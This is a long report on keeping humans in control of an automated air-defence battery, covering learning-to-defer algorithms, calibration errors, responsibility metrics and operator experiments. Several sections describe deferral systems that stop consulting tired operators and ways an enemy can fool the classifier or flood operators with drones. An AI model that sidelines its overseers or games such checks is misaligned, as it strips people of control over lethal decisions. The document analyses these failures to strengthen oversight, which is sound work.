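An improved version of Friday, which used these strategies, served about ten users around the clock from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it consistently made sensible decisions about whom to leave in control. This is unusually good evidence for a method of this kind, because real people depended on the system for months. However, the model assumed that users' answers were always correct. That is reasonable when Friday asks users about their own plans, but a battery operator has no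 such special knowledge of an approaching aircraft.

Combat aircraft have used a simple strategy of this kind. Inagaki describes a system that warns a pilot who is about to fly into the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond. The system can act on a rough estimate of the danger because an unnecessary climb usually does little harm, whereas an unnecessary missile launch cannot be undone unless somebody aborts it in time.

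### Learning from the operator's record

Designers rarely know how often an operator errs on each kind of case, so later methods estimate this from data. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes one such method, called learning to defer. The program trains on past cases for which the right answer and the human's decision are both known, and learns to classify some cases and pass the rest to the human. Training penalises the program for its own mistakes on the cases it keeps and for the human's mistakes on the cases it passes on. Madras and colleagues prove that the older approach, which applies a fixed penalty whenever the program passes on a case, is a special case of theirs in which the human's expected loss is the same every time.

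Their medical example shows the difference. A program is bad at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so a simple reject rule would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. It should also pass on cases of another illness that the doctor is very good at recognising, even when its own confidence is fairly high. The human may also have information that the program lacks, which in the battery's case could come from a telephone call from air traffic control.

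Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, restate a version that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020. It adds "defer" to the list of labels, beside "hostile" and "harmless". During training, the program gets credit for choosing the correct label, and also for choosing "defer" if the human was right about that case. The ideal result of this training is a simple rule. The program passes a case to the human if

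P(human is right) ≥ P(the program's most likely label is right).

In its basic form, this rule counts all mistakes equally, which makes it unsuitable for a weapon. In the base-defence example, a program that labels the aircraft hostile is right with probability 0.95. The attentive operator is right with probability 0.895, so the rule would leave the decision to the program, even though the operator would have stopped four out of five wrongful attacks. The hurried operator scores higher than the attentive one, at 0.941, because most of the aircraft are hostile and the hurried operator approves nearly everything.

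A designer can correct this by giving wrongful attacks a greater weight in training. Madras and colleagues' method allows other measures of loss, and they add a penalty for treating groups of people unequally. The designer then has to choose the weights, as in the expected-cost calculation.

Getting data on human decisions is a harder problem. Even for civilian decisions, Madras and colleagues found real records difficult to obtain and evaluate, so they simulated the human decision-makers. A hospital can at least collect thousands of scans and later diagnoses. The crew of an air defense battery may never have seen a real attack, and they may decide differently in an exercise than they would if they could actually shoot down an airliner.

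Some recent algorithms also choose which human to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this on images blurred with noise, using three simulated experts who each knew different categories. The program learned to send some images to the more suitable experts and handle the rest itself. A battery could similarly send slow tracks to an officer in contact with air traffic control and fast ones to the missile crew.

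### Operators who get tired

An operator's error rates also change during a shift. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists who examined mammograms. The share of healthy cases that they correctly cleared fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues' program tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and combines this with the pattern of tiredness learned in training. It sends the expert fewer cases when the expert is doing badly.

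They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over a working week. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.79 with ordinary deferral to 0.84. They had exaggerated the tiredness to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital could be smaller. In another test, they replayed the answers of three people who had labelled small photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, but the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance with so few answers.

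These results suggest that the method can make a team of human and machine more accurate. But it also builds the problem of the hurried operator into the system, because the program decides more cases itself as the human tires. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight if the program is wrong, and say that experts should remain able to override it. They add that the program learns about the expert only from the cases it passes on, so if it stops asking, it cannot detect that the expert has recovered. They suggest asking occasionally just to gather feedback. A battery should use recorded tracks rather than real aircraft to check whether an operator is alert again.

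*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also models how performance changes with workload, but trains the program under a coverage budget, which constrains the share of cases that the program decides itself. A maximum of 60 per cent would prevent it from removing the operator completely. The program would still choose which cases to decide itself, and these might include the attacks that most need a human.

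A system that changes the operator's role during a mission also needs a rule about who may make the change. Inagaki sets out the case for letting the computer do it. An operator who has time to instruct and supervise an automatic aid could probably do the job without it, so operators who most need help are the least able to request it. But computers fail, and watching for unexpected changes of role adds to the operator's work. One compromise is to let the battery bring the operator into a decision automatically, but require an officer's consent before it takes the operator out.

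Military experience with such aids is discouraging. A chapter in Williams and Scharre's volume discusses the Pilot's Associate, a US programme begun in 1986 to give fighter pilots an electronic crew member. Pilots mistrusted automated advice that differed from what they expected, especially in critical situations. According to one later assessment, the programme failed largely for lack of attention to what would make users accept the system. A 1992 survey of adaptive aids found that most had been unsuccessful, despite a growing number of promising demonstrations.

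### When the probability is wrong

All these calculations depend on the probability that goes into them. Chow's rule is optimal only if that probability is known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. Suppose the battery gives an aircraft a 0.95 probability of being hostile, but the true figure is 0.80. That is, of 100 aircraft that look like this one in these circumstances, 80 are hostile and 20 are harmless.

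With the attentive operator, the system asks because it calculates that asking will lead to a loss of 3.95. The real loss is 6.8, which is still less than the real loss of 8 from holding or 20 from firing without asking. The operator limits the damage from the error by stopping most of the wrongful attacks.

With the hurried operator, the system fires without asking because it calculates an expected loss of only 5. The true expected loss is 20, while holding fire would have reduced it to 8. For every 100 such aircraft, the system predicts that it will shoot down 5 harmless ones, but it shoots down 20. No human is in a position to notice the error, because the system has already calculated that asking the operator is not worthwhile.

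The mismatch between 0.95 and 0.80 is a calibration failure. A system is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. To test this, engineers can collect many tracks that the system scored at about 0.95 and count how many were hostile. A system that passes may still fail where the mix of aircraft is different, because calibration depends on that mix as well as on the software.

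Suppose that half of the unidentified aircraft in the test data were hostile. A score of 0.95 for a radar picture then means that a hostile aircraft is 19 times as likely as a harmless one to produce that picture. The army now moves the battery beside a civil air corridor, where only one unidentified aircraft in six is hostile. The odds that an aircraft is hostile are now 1 to 5 before anyone considers the radar picture. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 3.8 to 1, or a probability of about 0.79. The radar and the software work exactly as before, so the system still reports 0.95 unless someone enters the new proportion of hostile aircraft.

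A system can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about a dangerous group of cases. Suppose that it scores 1,000 tracks at 0.95. Of the 900 far from the corridor, 873 are hostile, and of the 100 close to it, 77 are hostile. In total, 950 are hostile, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, but 23 per cent of the aircraft near the corridor are harmless. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probabilities contain significant errors, and who proposed a separate threshold for each class. A designer could also set separate thresholds for different areas and demand more certainty near the corridor, although this helps only with groups that the designer has thought to separate.

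Unfamiliar objects are a harder problem, because there are no past cases to check the score against. Many classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among their labels. If those labels are "bomber", "fighter" and "airliner", the software must divide the probability for a weather balloon among those three, and it may assign one of them high confidence. The system then won't ask a human about an object it was never trained to recognize. An extra label for "unknown" helps if the training data contains enough strange objects, but the next strange object may resemble none of them. Madras and colleagues mention earlier research that found it hard to train a model to recognize what it hasn't learned, particularly about rare cases.

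An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. With the attentive operator, the battery asks for a decision only when the score is between about 0.76 and 0.96. If an enemy makes a bomber look slightly more like an airliner, its score can fall below 0.76, and the battery will hold fire without alerting anyone. To provoke an attack on a harmless aircraft, the enemy has to push that aircraft's score above 0.96. The enemy can also send 30 cheap drones to keep the operator busy. Once the system detects that the operator has started to approve everything, it stops asking, and the enemy then has to deceive only the classifier.

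Testing cannot give a reliable probability for cases that the enemy chooses after seeing how the system behaves. Researchers have started working on deferral that resists manipulation, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that offers algorithms with guarantees. Such guarantees generally cover a defined range of changes to the input, and an enemy can make changes outside that range.

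### Limits on the calculation

One reply is to set a minimum of human control that no calculation can lower. Scerri and colleagues built something similar into Friday, because users wanted to be certain that it would ask them in particular situations. A user could forbid an action, such as deciding without the user in the last five minutes before a meeting, and the program searched for the best strategy that never broke the rule. Scerri and colleagues proved that their search method respects these limits.

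A battery could likewise require approval before attacking any aircraft flying below 300 metres a second. With the hurried operator, the system would then ask, because asking has an expected loss of 6.19 and holding has one of 9.5. By the system's own figures, the rule adds 1.19 to the expected loss per aircraft. If the true probability is 0.80, asking has an expected loss of 18.16, compared with 20 for firing alone. The reduction is small because the operator still approves 80 per cent of the attacks on harmless aircraft. A minimum role for the human therefore needs a second rule to protect the operator's attention, such as a limit on how many requests they receive in a minute.

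Fixed rules can also contradict each other. Friday's planning method forbids any situation in which every action is forbidden, along with any earlier action that might lead to one. Suppose that the battery must not fire without approval and must not let a suspected bomber past the last firing point. It then needs an answer before the suspected bomber reaches that point. It can ask earlier, but it cannot guarantee that the operator will answer, so no plan satisfies both rules. Writing the rules formally lets designers discover this on a computer months before deployment.

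Another reply keeps the calculation but replaces the single probability with a cautious range. If the engineers trust only that the true figure lies between 0.80 and 0.98, the system can compare the worst cost of each option within that range:

| Operator | Fire alone | Hold fire | Ask | Lowest worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 20 | 9.8 | 6.8 | Ask |
| Hurried | 20 | 9.8 | 18.16 | Hold fire |

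This removes the worst result of the original calculation, since a bad operator now leads the system to hold fire instead of firing alone. If 0.95 was right, the caution raises the loss per aircraft from 5 to 9.5. A very wide range makes the system useless. If the range runs from 0 to 1, holding fire always has the lowest worst-case loss, so the battery never shoots. Somebody has to choose a range narrow enough to allow defence but wide enough to cover the enemy's tricks, and there is no obvious way to test that choice.

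The last reply is to hold fire whenever there is reason to distrust the system's figures, for example because the radar picture is unlike anything in the training data or the operator has not answered. This rule is easy to program and to explain to a crew. It suits the original example well, where missing an attacker counts as a loss of only 10. But if the battery protects a town and missing a bomber counts as a loss of 500, then at a true probability of 0.80 the expected loss is 400 for holding fire, 46 for asking the attentive operator and 20 for firing alone. Holding fire is by far the worst option, even though the system has overestimated the threat. A government that makes holding fire the default would therefore have to decide separately for each site whether to accept that risk, and tell the people the battery protects what it has decided.

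## Measuring how much the human contributes

An operator who approves every attack meets any requirement for human approval. On a day when the software makes no mistakes, that operator's log will look the same as a careful operator's. Designers therefore need to measure what the operator adds to tell whether a clearer screen, a longer time limit or a second officer has made any difference.

Engineers have tried to measure how much of the outcome the machine does not determine, while philosophers have asked whether the weapon's behaviour responds to the reasons of the right people. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

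### The share the machine leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to estimate how much the human contributes to an outcome. They call this contribution causal responsibility, which is distinct from blame.

The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the uncertainty that one yes-or-no answer removes. An event that happens nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess will usually be right. The general formulas are:

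```
H(X)    = − Σ p(x) log2 p(x)
Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y1...Ym, Ya, Ys) / H(Z)
```

*Z* is the action the whole system carries out. The *Y* terms are the machine's measurements, its analysis of them and the action it selects. The slash inside the brackets means "given", so the numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know everything the machine measured and concluded. In the model, only the human can account for that uncertainty. The result runs from 0, where the machine determines everything, to 1, where it determines nothing.

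For a weapon that labels each object as a target or not and leaves the last word to an operator, the formula becomes:

```
Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)
```

Here *Y* is the machine's label, *X* is the operator's choice to attack or hold, and *H(X,Y)* is the entropy of the two taken together. Suppose that the machine recommends attack half the time and the operator reverses 10 per cent of its recommendations, in both directions. The four combinations then have these probabilities:

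| | Operator attacks | Operator holds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine recommends attack | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Machine recommends holding | 0.05 | 0.45 |

*H(X)* and *H(Y)* are both 1, since each is an even split. The four cells give *H(X,Y)* ≈ 1.47, so the operator's share is (1.47 − 1) / 1, or about 0.47. If the operator always agrees, only two cells remain, each with probability 0.5, so *H(X,Y)* is 1 and the share is 0.

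An operator who reverses 10 per cent of the machine's recommendations scores nearly half the maximum, so the score cannot be read as a percentage of decisions. An operator who decides by coin toss scores 1, the maximum, while one who reverses every recommendation scores 0, because the machine's label then predicts the operator's choice perfectly.

The 2018 paper has the correct formula to copy when programming the measure. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which applies the model to a dairy's control room, both misprint the subtraction as *H(X,Y)* − *H(X)*. The example above would not reveal the error, because *H(X)* and *H(Y)* are equal in it.

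### What the model predicts for a weapon

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a simplified weapon whose operator sees the machine's label and has separate evidence, such as a camera picture when the machine relies on radar. Both sources are sometimes wrong. They assumed that the operator knows how reliable the machine is and combines the evidence perfectly.

The operator's share depends mainly on whether the operator or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects. If the machine's sensitivity, a standard measure of this ability, is more than double the operator's, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and at three times it is very close to 0. The share is 40 to 60 per cent when both are equally good. When both are equally poor, it is 60 to 80 per cent, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

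The human's share rises when the operator's priorities differ from the designers'. An operator who is far more reluctant to hit civilians than the designers were will often overrule even an excellent machine. In one set of calculations, a large difference in priorities raised the share from below 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

Designers can run this calculation before anyone builds the weapon. If it puts the operator's share at 3 per cent for a proposed division of labour, telling the operator to pay attention won't help much. The operator needs an independent source of evidence or a different task. But the share is a poor target for regulators. Douer and Meyer prove that, other things being equal, it falls as the machine improves, so a manufacturer required to reach 40 per cent could do so by fitting a worse classifier.

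They conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They also expect future weapons to tell combatants from civilians better than people do, but their model provides no evidence for this forecast.

In some designs, approval and veto control get the same score, because the operator makes the same choice from the same evidence. But the model ignores time, and the scores match only if the operator always answers. In the fast missile example from the previous section, an answer arrived soon enough in only 18 per cent of cases. Suppose that the operator who reverses 10 per cent of recommendations answers that rarely. Under veto control, where silence lets the machine's recommendation stand, the score drops from 0.47 to 0.13. Under approval control, where silence means holding fire, it rises to 0.88. The operator does equally little in both cases, but the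 formula counts everything that the machine's label fails to predict as the human's contribution, including a failure to answer.

Testers also have to choose which cases to count. If they count only the tracks on which the machine recommended attack, the recommendation never varies, so it cannot help predict the operator's decision. An operator who refuses one attack in a hundred then scores 1, while an operator who refuses none has no score because the formula divides by zero.

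### Informed and random reversals

The formula uses the machine's label and the operator's choice, but not what the target actually is. Suppose the machine labels 1,000 tracks, recommends attacking 500 of them, and is wrong about 50 of those and 50 of the rest. One operator spots all 100 mistakes and reverses them. Another reverses 50 recommendations in each group at random, which corrects about 10 of the machine's mistakes and adds about 90 new ones. Both operators score 0.47, although the first leaves no mistakes and the second leaves about 180.

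In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows the machine's reliability and so does not reverse its recommendations at random. Real operators may do so, so anyone who computes the score from an exercise also needs a separate figure for accuracy.

A later measure comes closer to separating the two operators. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, score a single past decision by how reasonable it was, given what the person knew:

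```
Rsnble(x) = e^U(x) / e^U(x*)
```

*U(x)* is the expected value of the chosen action, and *U(x\*)* is that of the best available action. The best choice scores 1 and a much worse one scores close to 0. In one example, an alert from the machine implies a 72 per cent chance of a real threat, but the operator's observations imply only 1 per cent. Combining the evidence correctly gives 8 per cent. The operator ignores the alert, and the threat turns out to be real. The decision still scores 1, because ignoring the alert had an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for acting on it.

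Most of the dice-thrower's reversals would score badly on this scale if the evidence supported the machine. But the score depends on the units used for the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten would not change which action is best, yet it would raise the score for acting on the alert from almost 0 to 0.2. An investigator would also have to reconstruct what the operator saw and how strongly it favored one action. The measure is therefore better suited to an inquiry after an attack than to certification beforehand.

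### Calculated, observed and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the model in two experiments, with 60 and 30 students at Tel Aviv University, who played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, a rectangle appeared on a screen, and the student decided whether it was a defective item, which tended to be longer, or an intact one. A red or green square showed how an automatic aid had classified the same item. The experimenters changed how much the lengths of defective and intact items overlapped to control how well students could judge by themselves, and they also varied the aid. Each student did 100 trials with each of two aids, the first 50 mainly for practice, and then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

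| Students' own ability | Aid | Calculated share | Observed share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six conditions, the model predicted the observed shares well, with a correlation of 0.98, and the correlation between observed shares and felt responsibility was 0.94. How responsible the students felt depended more on how good the aid seemed than on what they had contributed, so an operator's own account of being in control is weak evidence of actual control.

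The large discrepancies came when weak students worked with a strong aid. They should have contributed 12 per cent but contributed 46 and 43 per cent, because they overestimated their own ability. A tester who saw only the 46 per cent might take it for a healthy human role, even though the students did worse than the aid would have done alone.

The students, most of whom studied engineering, had a simple task, immediate feedback and no lives at stake. In other experiments, people have made the opposite error and accepted too much advice. The formula also assumes that behaviour is stable, so testers would have to repeat the measurement as crews learn, tire or move to a different place.

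### Responding to the right reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set a different standard. They adapt a theory of free will by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, as long as they control those actions in the right way. For a weapon, this gives two necessary conditions:

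- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, spell out that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

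On this account, presence and influence are not enough for meaningful control, because even a person with plenty of influence may misunderstand what the weapon can do. Devitt (2021) compares two archers in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The expert senses the wind and shoots during a lull. The novice wants to hit the target just as much but is not in meaningful control, because he or she shoots rashly and lacks the skill to guide the arrow to the target.

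Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Testers could apply the same idea to a weapon by running pairs of simulated attacks that differ in one respect. The weapon's behaviour should change if the difference is relevant, such as an ambulance at the gate of the radar station, and stay the same if it is irrelevant, such as the colour of the gate. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, so the share of pairs the weapon handles correctly could serve as a rough score.

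Tracking and the ResQu score can diverge sharply. Devitt imagines a missile that aborts by itself when a child walks into the targeted building after launch. Tracking improves because the abort responds to a reason that any decent commander would have, but the human's share in the outcome shrinks because the missile's own sensors triggered the abort. The dice-throwing operator has the reverse result, with a fairly high ResQu score of 0.47 but no response to reasons. Tracking is the better guide to whether an attack serves its proper purpose, but it does not show that the operator contributes anything useful.

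It is also much harder to specify, because paired scenarios cover only the reasons that somebody thought to list. Devitt cites an argument for banning autonomous weapons on the grounds that they cannot track the reasoning the law requires, including judgements of proportionality. Testers must also choose whose reasons count. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can follow its user's immediate intentions and still fail to serve the more distant aims behind them, as a weapon that obeys a panicking operator might. The same paper discusses the view that the reasons must be good ones, not just whatever motivates the person in charge, since otherwise a weapon that carried out a commander's revenge would count as well controlled.

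Tracing is easier to check, at least in principle. A certifying body could require the name of a responsible officer and ask that officer to predict the weapon's behaviour in scenarios they have not seen. Wrong predictions would show that the officer does not understand the weapon, but the test could not establish whether the officer will be on duty or will understand the next software update.

### Four properties for designers

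Since tracking and tracing are too abstract to build from, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties of a system under meaningful human control:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it ought to operate, and it stays inside that domain.
2. The humans and the software have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the situation and of each other.
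3. The responsibility that a person bears matches that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect the software's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The properties were illustrated with automated cars and hiring software, but they translate fairly easily to the air-defence battery. The domain would exclude situations that the battery can technically handle but should not be used in, such as firing where wreckage would land on a school. Compatible representations would rule out a screen on which the software labels anything inbound without a transponder "hostile" and the crew reads the label as "confirmed enemy". An operator with 6 seconds and no authority to refuse could not be blamed for a wrongful attack. Each launch would need a record linking it to the officer who set the limits.

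An auditor could check much of this from design documents, interviews and logs before deployment, and would probably catch a missing authority or an undefined domain. The audit would not measure how often the crew stops a wrongful attack. The properties came from a structured brainstorming exercise among engineers, philosophers and designers, so they are reasoned proposals that still need testing.

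### Tests with drivers and planted errors

Driving research has done the most to turn the philosophy into tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Suryana and others applied tracking and tracing to interviews with 103 Tesla users. The study found gaps between what drivers expected and what the cars did, and that some drivers followed the required procedures inconsistently. The method shows where control fails but sets no threshold for adequate control, and researchers have to adapt it to each case. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of drivers' behaviour with questionnaires and qualitative evidence to compare two ways of sharing control with a car. A similar combination would suit weapon crews, because their sense of control may be a poor guide to their influence.

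*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is stricter. It gives credit for human oversight only when evaluators have tested it by planting errors in a realistic workload. They record how many errors reviewers detect, how often reviewers intervene wrongly, how quickly they escalate problems and whether they have the authority to act. If reviewers cannot block or reverse an action, the claim of oversight fails outright. For claims with serious consequences, developers' measurements of their own systems don't count.

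This test separates the two operators who both scored 0.47. If the machine's 100 mistakes are planted errors, the careful operator catches all of them and reverses no correct recommendations. The operator who throws dice catches about 10 and reverses about 90 of the 900 correct recommendations. An operator who approves everything catches none. Of all these measures, planted errors give the most direct evidence that an operator would stop a wrongful attack, although only for the kinds of error that testers thought to plant.

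The practical difficulty is making the test long enough. *R-BED* calculates, for tests of AI agents, that 60 runs without a violation still leave open a true rate of up to 6 per cent. By the same arithmetic, an operator who catches all 60 planted airliners might still miss one in 17. If the crew sees 20 tracks an hour and one in 1,000 is a wrongly labelled airliner, which might be realistic, presenting 60 of them would take 3,000 hours. Testers can plant airliners more often and finish within a week, but the crew will soon learn to expect them and will look harder than on an ordinary night.

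## Experiments and surveys with human operators

Experimenters who recruit volunteers can make a machine's advice wrong half the time and collect enough mistakes to count within minutes. Most such experiments on targeting measure how often people abandon a judgement because a machine's advice contradicts it, which is the main danger under approval control. Few test for a further danger under veto control, that the operator does nothing while a wrongful attack goes ahead.

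### Approval against veto

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper directly compared approval and veto with each other and with manual control. Operators supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft that were looking for targets. They worked manually, approved each of the computer's proposals, or let the computer act unless they objected. The computer's advice was always right in some runs and right 95 per cent of the time in others. Approval had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and veto. The modes could not be ranked as simply on the operators' own ratings of workload, awareness and trust, because the effect of each mode depended on the other conditions.

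Approval predictably did better than manual control, since the computer did some of the work. Its advantage over veto is more interesting, because the computer can make the same proposals in both modes. Approval requires the operator to answer each proposal, while veto lets a bad one through if the operator is looking at another aircraft. The experiment is more than twenty years old and used at most four aircraft, so designers can't use it to predict how their own crews will perform. But it does give them a good reason to test veto control on their own weapon before relying on it.

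### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and rated their confidence. A robot then gave its own answer, which agreed with theirs half the time, at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

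Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were right. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. Participants in the laboratory met either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of it, while those online met one of three virtual robots.

| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
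| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants went against their first identification in 61.9 per cent of decisions in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online.

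The robot's advice was random, so it was as likely to contradict the laboratory participants when they were right as when they were wrong. They were right 72 per cent of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct participant, which was in about 72 per cent of the disagreements. A participant who always deferred to it would have been right in only 28 per cent of those cases.

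The participants had little evidence that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have worked it out because it disagreed with them so often. If a robot is right 90 per cent of the time, its user is right 72 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree in about 32 per cent of cases. Six or more disagreements in 12 trials would still happen about one time in six. So the experiment is better evidence that people defer to a machine of unknown quality than that they ignore signs of a bad one. Operators who never find out what their missile hit similarly have little evidence of how well it selects targets.

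Participants who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (66 out of 100) than those who changed theirs (49). When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though the agreement was random. Operators' confidence after seeing the machine's label is therefore poor evidence that they checked the label independently.

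The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which suggests that they took the task seriously.

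### Identifying aircraft

In the drone task, the symbol disappeared before the robot gave its answer, so participants could compare the answer only with their memory of the symbol. Another pair of experiments used pictures of aircraft that people could check against a guide.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person identified ten aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden.

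Participants then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They read that this adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their answer.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Success in practice also made people less likely to change their answers. Those who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI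 advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who identified none correctly.

The advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. In a more informative analysis of people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. However, the researchers did not assign people's AI backgrounds, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways too.

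Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform this task differently from the relatively junior personnel who would do it in practice, but a later experiment gave reason to expect a difference. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

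In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex. Wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Cadets averaged 77 per cent in practice and the public 52 per cent, so the cadets probably had more opportunities to be misled, yet they made fewer of these mistakes.

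Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were the 45 per cent of those invited who volunteered. All attended one American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries and had done the task three years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people. Randomly assigning some cadets to a course on automation bias would test the effect of training much better.

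The same experiment measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful. Only about half the trials had correct advice, so these rates mean that people kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten of those trials. Many had presumably already given the right answer, so had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

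Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as extensively tested, while the younger members of the public in the comparison group hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the supposedly tested adviser in this experiment was wrong as often as the other, so the description misled those who relied on it. Crews that have learned to rely on test results therefore need those results to be accurate.

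### Advice about acceptable harm

Operators also have to judge how much harm an attack may cause. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, based on the presence of enemies and the risk to others nearby. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI, and with a conservative one. In the morally difficult cases, the AI's input influenced their decisions. The cadets reported feeling less responsible when working with either AI.

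The loss of felt responsibility matters because a conservative system also produced it. Designers who use cautious software to make operators more careful may also lead them to regard the decision as partly the software's. An indirect measure of the cadets' sense of agency, their feeling of causing what happened, rose in the morally difficult cases. People's reports of their responsibility may therefore differ from what an indirect test suggests.

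Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, asked whether people would be harder to sway once they knew their adviser well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked on simulated command tasks, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then faced five options in an imaginary war, ranging from saving all the civilians but no soldiers, with about 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers but no civilians, with about 4 million.

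Before any advice, 61 per cent of the cadets chose one of the three middle compromises. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share who changed was 49 per cent with the robot adviser and 48 per cent with the human adviser. When the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. About half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

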